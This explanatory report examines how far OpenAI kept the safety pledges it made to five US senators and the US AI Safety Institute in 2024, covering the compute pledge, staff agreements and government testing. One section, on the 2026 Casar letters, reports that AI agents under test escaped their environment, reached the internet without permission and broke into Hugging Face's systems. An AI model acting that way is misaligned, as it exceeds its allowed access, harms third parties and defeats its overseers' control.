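# OpenAI's 2024 safety pledges to US senators and the US AI Safety Institute, and how far they were kept

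## Why senators questioned OpenAI in July 2024

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They asked twelve questions about the safety of its AI systems and its treatment of staff. The letter followed ten weeks of resignations and critical press reports, and the senators cited many of those reports in footnotes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed a reply on 31 July, and Altman followed on 1 August with a post on the social network X. The reply and the post contain pledges on computing power for safety research, contracts that barred former employees from criticising the company, ways for staff to raise concerns, and early access to new models for government testers.

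### OpenAI, compute and the Superalignment team

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab and became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022, according to a June 2024 *New York Times* story excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*. Its charter states its mission as developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that "benefits all of humanity". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the company defines AGI as autonomous systems that can perform the most economically valuable work. In 2024 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. But its research cost billions of dollars a year, and Hetzner (2024) noted in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that the money had to come from investors such as Microsoft, so OpenAI had to constantly deliver results ahead of rivals like Google.

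Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run and study AI models, mostly on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI rations compute among its teams through a budget it reassesses every quarter. A research group with few GPUs cannot test its ideas on large models, so a promised share of compute matters about as much to it as a promised number of staff.

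OpenAI made such a promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Alignment means getting an AI system to follow human intent. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that humans would not be able to supervise systems far more intelligent than themselves, and conceded that it had no way to steer or control one. It also thought such a system could arrive within the decade.

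The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of compute to multiply its work. Before relying on it, the team would search it automatically for problematic behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI set a goal of four years and dedicated a fifth of the compute it had already secured to the problem. This work was in addition to other teams' efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer.

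Later that month, OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their models. More than a dozen companies had signed up by the end of 2023. The White House said the pledge would stay in effect until similar regulation came into force, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in Maine's Sun Journal.

### The resignations of May 2024

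In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying it had lost faith in him. Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman and told him the news. Staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever lost his board seat and, Kahn reported, never came back to work, though he formally remained an employee for another six months.

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in early 2024. William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April after losing confidence in the leadership. OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had contributed to the Superalignment announcement, saying he had leaked information. He called the dismissal politically motivated.

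On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ..." and that he would turn to a project that meant a lot to him personally. Jakub Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist. Within hours Leike wrote "I resigned" on X, but he gave no reasons until 17 May, so some accounts date his resignation to that day.

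Leike explained his resignation by criticizing OpenAI, saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until it came to a breaking point, and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute in the preceding months. According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running record of the departures on an online forum, he thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

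Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, appears to have taken over the alignment work, but he too had left by late August. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint post and wrote that safety work had to keep rising to "match the stakes of each new model". Kahn read the post as giving much more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on future ones.

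Also in May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across the company. Staff continued to leave. Kokotajlo, a former employee who had become a critic of the company, estimated in an August interview with Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

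### The press reports behind the letter

The senators cited five newspaper and magazine stories in an opening footnote and others beside particular questions. The earliest, Samuel's *I lost trust* (2024) in Vox, described OpenAI's loss of staff who cared about safety. Vox also reported in May that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and losing the equity they had already earned. Willison (2024) quotes the key passage, and AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reproduces the start of the follow-up story the senators cited. Altman said he had not known of the equity provision and was embarrassed by it.

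On 21 May, *Fortune* published Kahn's report, in which half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team said it never received the compute OpenAI had promised. The senators cited the report beside their first question.

The *New York Times* published two of the stories. On 4 June it reported that nine current and former employees had warned of a culture of recklessness and secrecy at OpenAI. Some staff also signed an open letter that month asking AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks.

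A month later the paper reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online staff forum (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, *Times* text in The Star, 2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The breach led Aschenbrenner to write to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed many of his later claims about its work and said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

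The remaining two stories appeared in the *Washington Post* on 12 and 13 July. In the first, staff said that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date; the company said it "didn't cut corners". The second was about whistleblowers who had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted what staff could tell the authorities. Their letter to the SEC's chair was dated 1 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had received a copy and gave it to the press.

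### The US AI Safety Institute

The senators asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would let US government agencies test its next major model before release. The government had a body for that kind of work, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), but it was only a few months old. It grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and launched in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly directed it, and its task was to develop tests, testbeds and guidelines for advanced AI.

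The institute needed the companies' consent to get early access to their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a rival developer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

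### The five senators and their letter

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii and a senior member of the Senate committee on commerce, science and transportation, led the group. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine signed with him. The *Washington Post*, which obtained the letter first, called them five Senate Democrats, although King is an independent who sits with the party. In 2018 Schatz had introduced the AI in Government Act, one of the first AI bills to become law. The day after the letter went out, he said in a press release that companies should be "holding up their end of the bargain" on safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

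The letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) published, asked OpenAI to reply by 13 August 2024. The senators argued that the public had to be able to trust a leading AI company on its governance, testing, employment practices and "fidelity to its public promises and mission". As a second reason for writing, they pointed out that OpenAI was working with national security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure.

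Congress had few options besides questioning the company. A bipartisan group of senators had recommended $32 billion for AI research and development earlier in the year, but a comprehensive law was becoming less likely as the 2024 election approached, the *Post* reported in *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024), republished by ITPro Today. The White House relied largely on voluntary commitments and an executive order that required developers to share test results for the most powerful models. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" and wanted hearings and an investigation.

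Other members of Congress also pressed the company. On 19 and 29 July, Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records, and Grassley (2024) then asked about its employment and exit agreements, with a deadline of 15 August. CapEdge reports that after OpenAI's July reply to Schatz's group, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sought more detail on its answers.

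### Timeline, July 2023 to August 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House publishes voluntary safety commitments by OpenAI and other developers |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues his executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman, who soon returns |
| February 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute launches |
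| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike announce their resignations |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike explains his departure; Bloomberg reports the end of the Superalignment team; Vox reports on the exit agreements |
| 21 May 2024 | *Fortune* reports that the team never got its promised compute |
| 4 June 2024 | The *New York Times* reports warnings by current and former staff |
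| 1 July 2024 | Whistleblowers' letter to the chair of the SEC |
| 4 July 2024 | The *New York Times* reports the 2023 hack |
| 12–13 July 2024 | The *Washington Post* reports on GPT-4o testing and on the SEC complaint |
| 22 July 2024 | Five senators send Altman twelve questions |
| 31 July 2024 | Kwon signs OpenAI's reply |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman posts on X about compute, the US AI Safety Institute and staff speech |
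| 13 August 2024 | The senators' deadline |
| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |

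## Reading the reply: which of the twelve questions got a commitment

Kwon's letter of 31 July 2024 is not set out as twelve numbered answers, so readers have to match its passages to the senators' questions to see which ones OpenAI answered. The letter runs to at least six pages. Kwon addressed the ninth question, on early access for government testers, on page 2, and the second, on non-disparagement terms, on pages 5 and 6. Warren and Trahan (2024), who wrote to OpenAI a week later, gave page references for the passages they quoted.

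### How to sort a company's answers

The twelve questions call for different kinds of answer. In questions 2, 3 and 9 the senators asked OpenAI to confirm or commit to something. In questions 1, 8 and 11 they asked about its plans. Questions 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 were mostly about how the company already worked, and question 12 was a request for documents. A description of existing practice is a good reply to question 7, on whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release, but a poor reply to question 9, on whether OpenAI will commit to giving government agencies its next model, because a company can describe its testing without sharing the model.

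The verb in the answer also helps to identify a commitment. In a commitment, the company says it will do something or stop doing it, and an outsider could in principle catch it failing. A statement that OpenAI will not enforce a certain kind of contract is a commitment, because one lawsuit to enforce such a contract against a former employee would break it. "Moving towards an agreement" doesn't count, because negotiations can collapse without anyone breaking a promise. Much of the language in corporate letters is even vaguer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. That sentence names no protocol, so nobody could use it to show that the company had skipped one.

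If the company made the same promise before anyone asked, its answer restates an existing commitment. Repeating a promise to legislators has some value because it puts the wording on record with people who can call for hearings, but it adds nothing to what the company had already promised. The wording can also change, so it helps to compare the two versions.

The last check is for words in the question that are missing from the answer. In question 3, the senators asked about provisions that could penalise outspoken staff, and gave the example of excluding someone from a tender offer, where holders of a private company's equity can sell it. OpenAI's answer covered cancelling equity but not tender offers, and an employee excluded from those could keep their shares but have no way to sell them.

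These checks give four classes. A new commitment is a checkable promise that the company had not made before, and a restated commitment is one that it had already made. Existing practice is anything the company describes as already done or under way. No answer means that the company did not address the question.

The table applies them to the passages of the reply that Bloomberg, the *Washington Post*, Warren and Trahan, and two critics quoted or summarised in August 2024. So "No answer" in the table, or any remark that OpenAI left something out, means that none of these sources reported it.

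| No. | What the senators asked | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will OpenAI honour its pledge of 20 percent of its computing resources for safety research? By what steps, or what is the real percentage? | Restated commitment | OpenAI cited its July 2023 pledge and wrote "We continue to uphold this commitment." It gave no steps and no current percentage. |
| 2 | Will it confirm that it won't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Restated commitment | OpenAI had announced this in May 2024. It kept an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company makes the same promise to the employee. |
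| 3 | Will it remove other provisions that could penalise staff who speak out, such as exclusion from tender offers? | Restated commitment, in part | OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which staff have already earned. It did not mention tender offers. |
| 4 | Can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and have they raised any about cybersecurity? | Existing practice | OpenAI described an anonymous "Integrity Line", which it opened in March 2024. It did not say whether staff had raised cybersecurity concerns. |
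| 5 | How does it stop thieves and foreign adversaries from taking its models and research? | Existing practice | OpenAI cited its recruitment of General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and some research grants. |
| 6 | Does it follow the non-retaliation and whistleblower rules that it sets for its suppliers? | Existing practice | OpenAI wrote that its employee handbook "expressly prohibits harassment and retaliation" against staff who raise issues. |
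| 7 | Does it let independent experts test its systems before release? | Existing practice | OpenAI said that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of GPT-4o. |
| 8 | Does it plan to involve independent experts in testing and in governance, such as its safety committee? | Existing practice | OpenAI pointed to the committee, which was then reviewing the company's processes. |
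| 9 | Will it commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model for testing before release? | Existing practice | OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute. That describes talks. |
| 10 | How does it monitor released models, what misuse has it seen, and how large must a problem be before it notices? | Existing practice | OpenAI described closing the accounts of some hostile operations. It gave no scale. |
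| 11 | Will it publish retrospective impact assessments of its released models? | No answer | Nothing in the reply addressed the question. |
| 12 | Can it document how it will meet its voluntary commitments to the White House? | Restated commitment | OpenAI cited the commitments again without evidence that it had kept them. |

On this reading, none of the twelve questions drew a new commitment. Four answers restate earlier promises, seven describe existing practice, and question 11 got no answer. This count is a little unfair to OpenAI, because five of the seven descriptions answered questions about practice. Of the six questions about future conduct, which are a better test, three (1, 2 and 3) got an earlier promise, two (8 and 9) got a description, and question 11 got no answer.

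Some of these classifications are open to argument. The answer to question 2 comes closest to a plain yes, but OpenAI had already told former staff the same thing in May, and the exception for mutual agreements makes the answer narrower than the question. It could still be called a new commitment, since OpenAI had not given it to Congress in writing before. In the answer to question 9, early access to OpenAI's next model depended on a contract that did not yet exist, though the senators had asked for a commitment without that condition. It could be read as a promise because Warren and Trahan summarised it as an agreement in which OpenAI will "provide early access" to the model.

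OpenAI also told the senators about things that none of the twelve questions had directly raised. It said that a Deployment Safety Board approves the release of models above a certain capability threshold, but it didn't state the threshold. It mentioned its support for the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have given the US AI Safety Institute a formal role in writing voluntary standards. It also said it had held back a voice-cloning tool and its video generator Sora, partly over safety concerns. Delaying a product costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a statement of values. But both products posed familiar risks such as impersonation, while the resignations and press reports behind the senators' letter were mostly about more powerful future systems.

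### The August post

Altman's post on X the next day was much shorter. He introduced it as "a few quick updates about safety at openai", and it covered compute, government testing and employees' freedom to speak.

Altman opens the compute sentence with "as we said last july", presenting it as a restatement of an earlier commitment, but he worded it differently from Kwon. In the letter, Kwon referred to 20 percent of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, to be used over several years. Altman dropped both qualifications and wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources". Someone who had seen only the post could reasonably think that OpenAI spent a fifth of all its computing power on safety every year.

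On government testing, he wrote that OpenAI's team "has been working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement", under which the company "would provide early access to our next foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a company builds its products on. The agreement was not yet finished, and the access depended on it. He did not say when it would be signed, how early the access would come, or what the institute could do with its findings.

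Much of the press still reported a promise. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI* (2024) and Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next* (2024) did so in their headlines, and Engadget's opening sentence said that OpenAI "will give" the institute access. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* used the present tense, as if testers already had the model. PetaPixel also quotes an X user who took the post to mean that no future model would come out until a federal official had approved it.

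Altman had not offered the government a veto. A week later, Warren and Trahan asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release. The agreement the institute announced on 29 August covered early access for evaluation and joint work on reducing risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). The headlines of 1 August were therefore four weeks early. Because the agreement was not binding, OpenAI could withdraw even after signing it.

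Altman wrote that he wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns, a wish that nobody can check. He also made a claim that can be checked, that in May OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement terms for current and former employees" and given up its right to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used. He did not mention the exception for mutual agreements, which Kwon had spelled out to the senators a day earlier.

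One update in the post repeats a pledge, one reports talks, and one reports changes OpenAI had made in the spring, so none is a new commitment.

### The charge that OpenAI avoided the questions

Two AI safety commentators reviewed the reply in early August, and both concluded that OpenAI had been evasive. One thought the company had ignored every important question, and singled out the ones about tender offers, whether staff had raised cybersecurity concerns, and government access to the next model. The other objected mainly to the form. He argued that a list of questions should get a list of answers, and that general statements hide that a company has declined to answer.

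He also made the best point in OpenAI's defence, which is that a letter from senators does not have the force of law, and senators can and do ask for unreasonable things. A company may tell them that it won't answer, or will answer only in part, and take the consequences. Any company would have hesitated to answer some of the twelve questions. Question 10 asked how large a misuse problem must be before OpenAI's monitoring was highly likely to catch it, and a published figure would help anyone trying to stay below it. A detailed public answer to question 5, on protecting models from theft, could help someone steal them.

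That defence works for questions 5 and 10 but is much weaker for the three that the first critic picked. The senators had named tender offers, so OpenAI could hardly have missed the point, and it could have answered in one sentence. The critic was puzzled, since he thought the company had little to gain by shutting former staff out of sales and a good deal to gain by ruling that out. The omission is as likely to have been careless as deliberate. The senators could have guessed the answer on cybersecurity concerns, since the press had already reported Aschenbrenner's warning to the board. OpenAI could have answered the question about government access by saying whether it would hand over the next model even if the talks failed.

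The charge is weakest on questions 4, 6 and 7. In its answers to the senators, OpenAI named a month, cited a handbook rule and gave a figure for the number of experts. Other lawmakers could build on these details.

### What binds a company that writes to Congress

OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. Congress can compel information through the House, the Senate and their committees, but not through individual members alone. The Office of Legal Counsel (2017), which advises the executive branch on the law, quoted a 1978 appeals court decision, *Exxon Corp. v. FTC*, on this point. Members may ask for information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice summary of the opinion, but those requests cannot be enforced by subpoena or contempt proceedings. The opinion is about requests to government agencies, but the same limit applies when members write to a company. In the letter that Senator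 Brian Schatz's office published, the five senators cited no committee and signed as senators, so their deadline of 13 August was not legally binding.

A company that chooses to answer can still be prosecuted for lying, though less easily than one might expect. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement, or conceal a material fact, in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. A falsehood is material, roughly, if it could influence the official who receives it.

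The law has a large exception for Congress. In 1995 the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that a court is neither a "department" nor an "agency" under the old wording, and several lower courts then took the law to cover only statements to the executive branch. Congress responded with the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, which extended the law to the other two branches again but limited its reach in legislative matters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, the law applies in legislative matters only to administrative business, such as claims for payment, procurement and legally required documents, and to investigations or reviews authorised by a committee, subcommittee, commission or "office of the Congress". One of Congress's aims was to let constituents write to their senators without fear of prosecution over a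 mistake.

OpenAI's reply almost certainly falls outside both. It wasn't administrative business, and the senators claimed no committee's authority. A prosecutor might argue that a senator's own office is an "office of the Congress", but that reading would leave little of the exception, since constituents write to those same offices. Even in a committee inquiry, breaking a promise made in the reply would not in itself have made it a false statement. A prosecutor would have had to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it. The greater risk would be in the reply's factual claims, such as the number of outside experts or the statement that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

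The exception does not extend to the executive branch. The U.S. Department of Justice says prosecutors should treat any statement there as covered, whether written or oral, sworn or unsworn. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department, so a material lie to its testers about a model would come under section 1001. So would one to the Securities and Exchange Commission, to which the OpenAI whistleblowers had complained that same month. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk when it talks to a regulator's staff than when it answers five senators.

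The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on public claims whether or not Congress has asked about them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under long-standing policy, the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices about a product. The August post is a more natural target than the letter because the head of a company that sells subscriptions addressed it to everyone. But the FTC would have to show that customers care how OpenAI divides its computing power, and that they took a loosely worded sentence to mean something definite. A specific, false claim about how the company tested a product would be far easier to pursue.

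For staff, the notices OpenAI sent them in May and July 2024 probably carry the most legal weight. A company will struggle to enforce a contract term after telling a former employee in writing that it releases them from it, whereas the same promise made to senators may give the employee no evidence to use in court.

### Who followed up

The public got the reply through the *Washington Post*, which put it online. Warren and Trahan's footnotes link to that copy. At least one of the five senators had an earlier reply from OpenAI on his website, in which Makanju (2024), the company's vice-president of global affairs, answered Warner's questions about an industry accord on deceptive AI in elections. It is unclear whether any of the five published the July reply or wrote to OpenAI about it again.

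Other members of Congress did press further. Grassley wrote to OpenAI on 1 August. His staff were still waiting for the employment agreements they had requested in July, a spokesperson said, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a *Washington Post* story reprinted by the Press Herald. He also asked how many times employees had sought the company's permission to take concerns to federal authorities, and whether the SEC was investigating OpenAI. Liz Bourgeois, OpenAI's spokesperson, answered that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency and that the company had updated its documents.

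Warren and Trahan asked for evidence, by 22 August, to support the descriptions in Kwon's letter. He had mentioned the Integrity Line, so they asked how many reports it had received, how many had gone to the board, and whether anyone had suffered for using it. He had also cited the employee handbook, so they requested every version since January 2022 and asked which document would take precedence if the handbook and an employee's contract disagreed. They also asked for the May and July notices to staff and the threshold above which the Deployment Safety Board takes over. Most of these requests are for a figure or a document, so a general statement would clearly be a non-answer. Warren and Trahan had no more power to compel a reply than the five senators had.

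### The Casar letters of 2026

Two years later, another group in Congress had a similar exchange with OpenAI over a much more serious event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 other House members sent Altman a letter with 23 questions about it, many with several parts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They wanted answers by 24 August and the logs published.

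OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the response was "insufficient". The company had not released the logs and had instead referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post, an outside investigation by the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar did not accept the outside investigation as a substitute for the logs. OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. They could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which began a month after the agents first got through OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May.

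OpenAI had responded much as it did in 2024, by pointing to existing work. But Casar publicly listed what was missing, which the five senators are not known to have done. Several of the nine items on his list are requests for numbers. He had asked how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and the company had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without giving a number. He had also asked for the task instructions and scoring incentives that the agents received, which OpenAI had not released. The members had asked for one real commitment, to safeguards that would guarantee against a repeat. They had also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before those safeguards existed. Casar wrote that the response was "silent on both".

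The 2026 questions were better designed than those of 2024. Casar's group asked mainly for dates, numbers and records, whereas the senators had mostly asked OpenAI what it would promise. In question 22, the group compared an old promise with OpenAI's later conduct. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to develop ways to measure long-range autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. Nearly a year later, in February 2026, the company acknowledged that it still had no robust test. That month it released a model that it rated high risk for cybersecurity, and it left out certain safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework prescribes because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. The members asked what OpenAI would do now that its models plainly had this ability, a question that a general statement about commitment to safety would not answer.

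Casar's group asked better questions but did not get a better response, at least at the first attempt. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it. His group also lacked the backing of a committee. In their August letter, the members called on Congress to hold hearings and open a full investigation. A committee that did so could subpoena the logs, and OpenAI's answers to it would come under section 1001.

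## Checking the compute pledge: 20 percent of what, for whom, by when

OpenAI told the five senators that it was upholding its pledge to spend a fifth of its compute on safety. By August 2024, though, four versions of that pledge were in print, and they differed on the total from which the fifth is taken, who or what gets the compute, and the deadline. In the invented example below, the choice of total alone changes the amount of compute pledged by a factor of forty.

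### Four wordings

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. A year later, senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to put 20 percent of its computing resources into AI safety research (US Senate, 2024). Kwon's reply of 31 July still limited which compute the 20 percent applied to, but gave only a vague period. Altman's post the next day, reproduced by NDTV, gave neither a limit nor a period.

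| Version | Base | Beneficiary | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 5 July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | Four years, so July 2027 |
| Senators' letter, 22 July 2024 | "its computing resources" | "research on AI safety" | None |
| July reply, 31 July 2024 | Resources "we had secured" by July 2023 | "AI safety", across the whole company | "a multi-year period" |
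| August post, 1 August 2024 | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts across the entire company" | None |

In their letter, the senators changed all three terms of the pledge. They left out "secured to date" and the four-year period, and they broadened one research problem to AI safety research in general. They were probably just abbreviating, since their footnote links to the 2023 announcement and to *Fortune*'s story about the team's missing compute, but their wording was easier for OpenAI to say yes to. Their follow-up questions also helped the company. If the answer was yes, they asked OpenAI to describe its steps, and they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI said yes, so it was not asked for a percentage.

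Kwon then further widened the range of work that could receive the compute. The senators had written about research, but he wrote about "safety efforts happening across our company", which covers a lot of work that isn't research, such as filtering harmful requests or closing abusive accounts.

Reporters mostly repeated a shortened version of the pledge. Bloomberg summarised Kwon's letter as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years, omitting the wording that tied the percentage to its resources as of July 2023. Even Kahn, who broke the *Fortune* story and was mostly careful about this distinction, wrote "its computing power" in one sentence and "then-available computing resources" in another.

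Kwon and Altman were both restating the 2023 pledge, so it should be judged by its original wording. The 2024 versions are mainly useful as evidence of how the company wanted people to read it. Altman's sentence is hard to interpret without the original, because he doesn't specify in his post which resources "the computing resources" are.

### A fifth of what

Compute can be measured as a rate, such as the capacity of a cluster of chips, or as an amount, such as the chip-hours an experiment uses. OpenAI gave no unit in 2023, so "the compute we've secured to date" could mean the chips it could already use, a fixed quantity of chip-hours, or everything it had under contract, including chips due for delivery years later.

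The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous. "Over the next four years" can describe how long OpenAI would take to spend the compute or the years for which it had secured the compute. Press reports differed from the start. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", whereas The Decoder wrote of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". Readers on online forums also disagreed. One was fairly sure that OpenAI meant a fifth of all the compute it would have for four years, unless it ended up with more than it was then projecting. Another pointed out that compute secured to date is different from future compute, which was bound to grow, but still thought the amount was far larger than anyone had expected.

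On the day of the announcement, Leike described the pledge in the narrower way, posting that OpenAI was committing 20 percent of "its compute to date". That base looks small in hindsight, but Leike, who expected to use the compute, thought the commitment was the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then.

To see how far apart the readings are, suppose OpenAI's compute in the four years from July 2023 is 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in all. These figures are invented and the real ones may look quite different, but the tripling represents fast growth.

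| Reading of the base | Calculation | Units owed | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off stock, equal to one year of the July 2023 capacity | 20% of 100 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The July 2023 capacity, running for four years | 20% of 100, four times | 80 | 2% |
| Capacity under contract by July 2023, here 100 in the first year and 300 in each later year | 20% of 1,000 | 200 | 5% |
| All compute in the four years | 20% of 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

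Growth accounts for most of this. If OpenAI's compute had stayed at 100 units a year, the four-year total would be 400 units, and a fifth would be 80 whether the pledge applied to July 2023 capacity or to all compute over the period. If compute had doubled every year instead of tripling, the total would be 1,500 units, and the 80 units would be a little over 5 percent of it. The faster the company's compute grows, the smaller the share covered by a pledge based on July 2023 capacity.

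If OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity, safety researchers get 20 units every year. That is 20 percent of the company's compute in the first year, under 7 percent in the second, about 2 percent in the third and less than 1 percent in the fourth. Alignment research often means running experiments on the largest available models, which grow with the company's total compute, so 20 units are enough for fewer such experiments each year.

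Of the possible readings, 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute is the hardest to defend from the 2023 text, because the words "secured to date" would then have no purpose. But it is the most natural reading of the senators' question and of Altman's post. OpenAI had three chances in thirteen months to say plainly that the 20 percent was of a fixed amount, and it came closest with Kwon's "had secured". One of the two commentators who reviewed his letter in August 2024 called that sentence close to the most misleading way of conveying the limit. The criticism is a little harsh on Kwon, who kept the past tense, but it would be fair if applied to Altman, who dropped it and had more readers.

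### Who the compute was for

In the July reply, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company and had never meant it for one team alone. The 2023 announcement supports only one of these two claims.

OpenAI did not reserve the compute for the Superalignment team. Right after the pledge, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment. This wording left OpenAI room to give some of the compute to other groups.

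But the purpose was much narrower than safety in general. The compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which OpenAI defined in the same announcement as ensuring that systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on other risks such as misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and overreliance. That statement is about the team's work and doesn't mention compute, but OpenAI stated the purpose of the compute separately, and reducing bias in ChatGPT isn't part of it.

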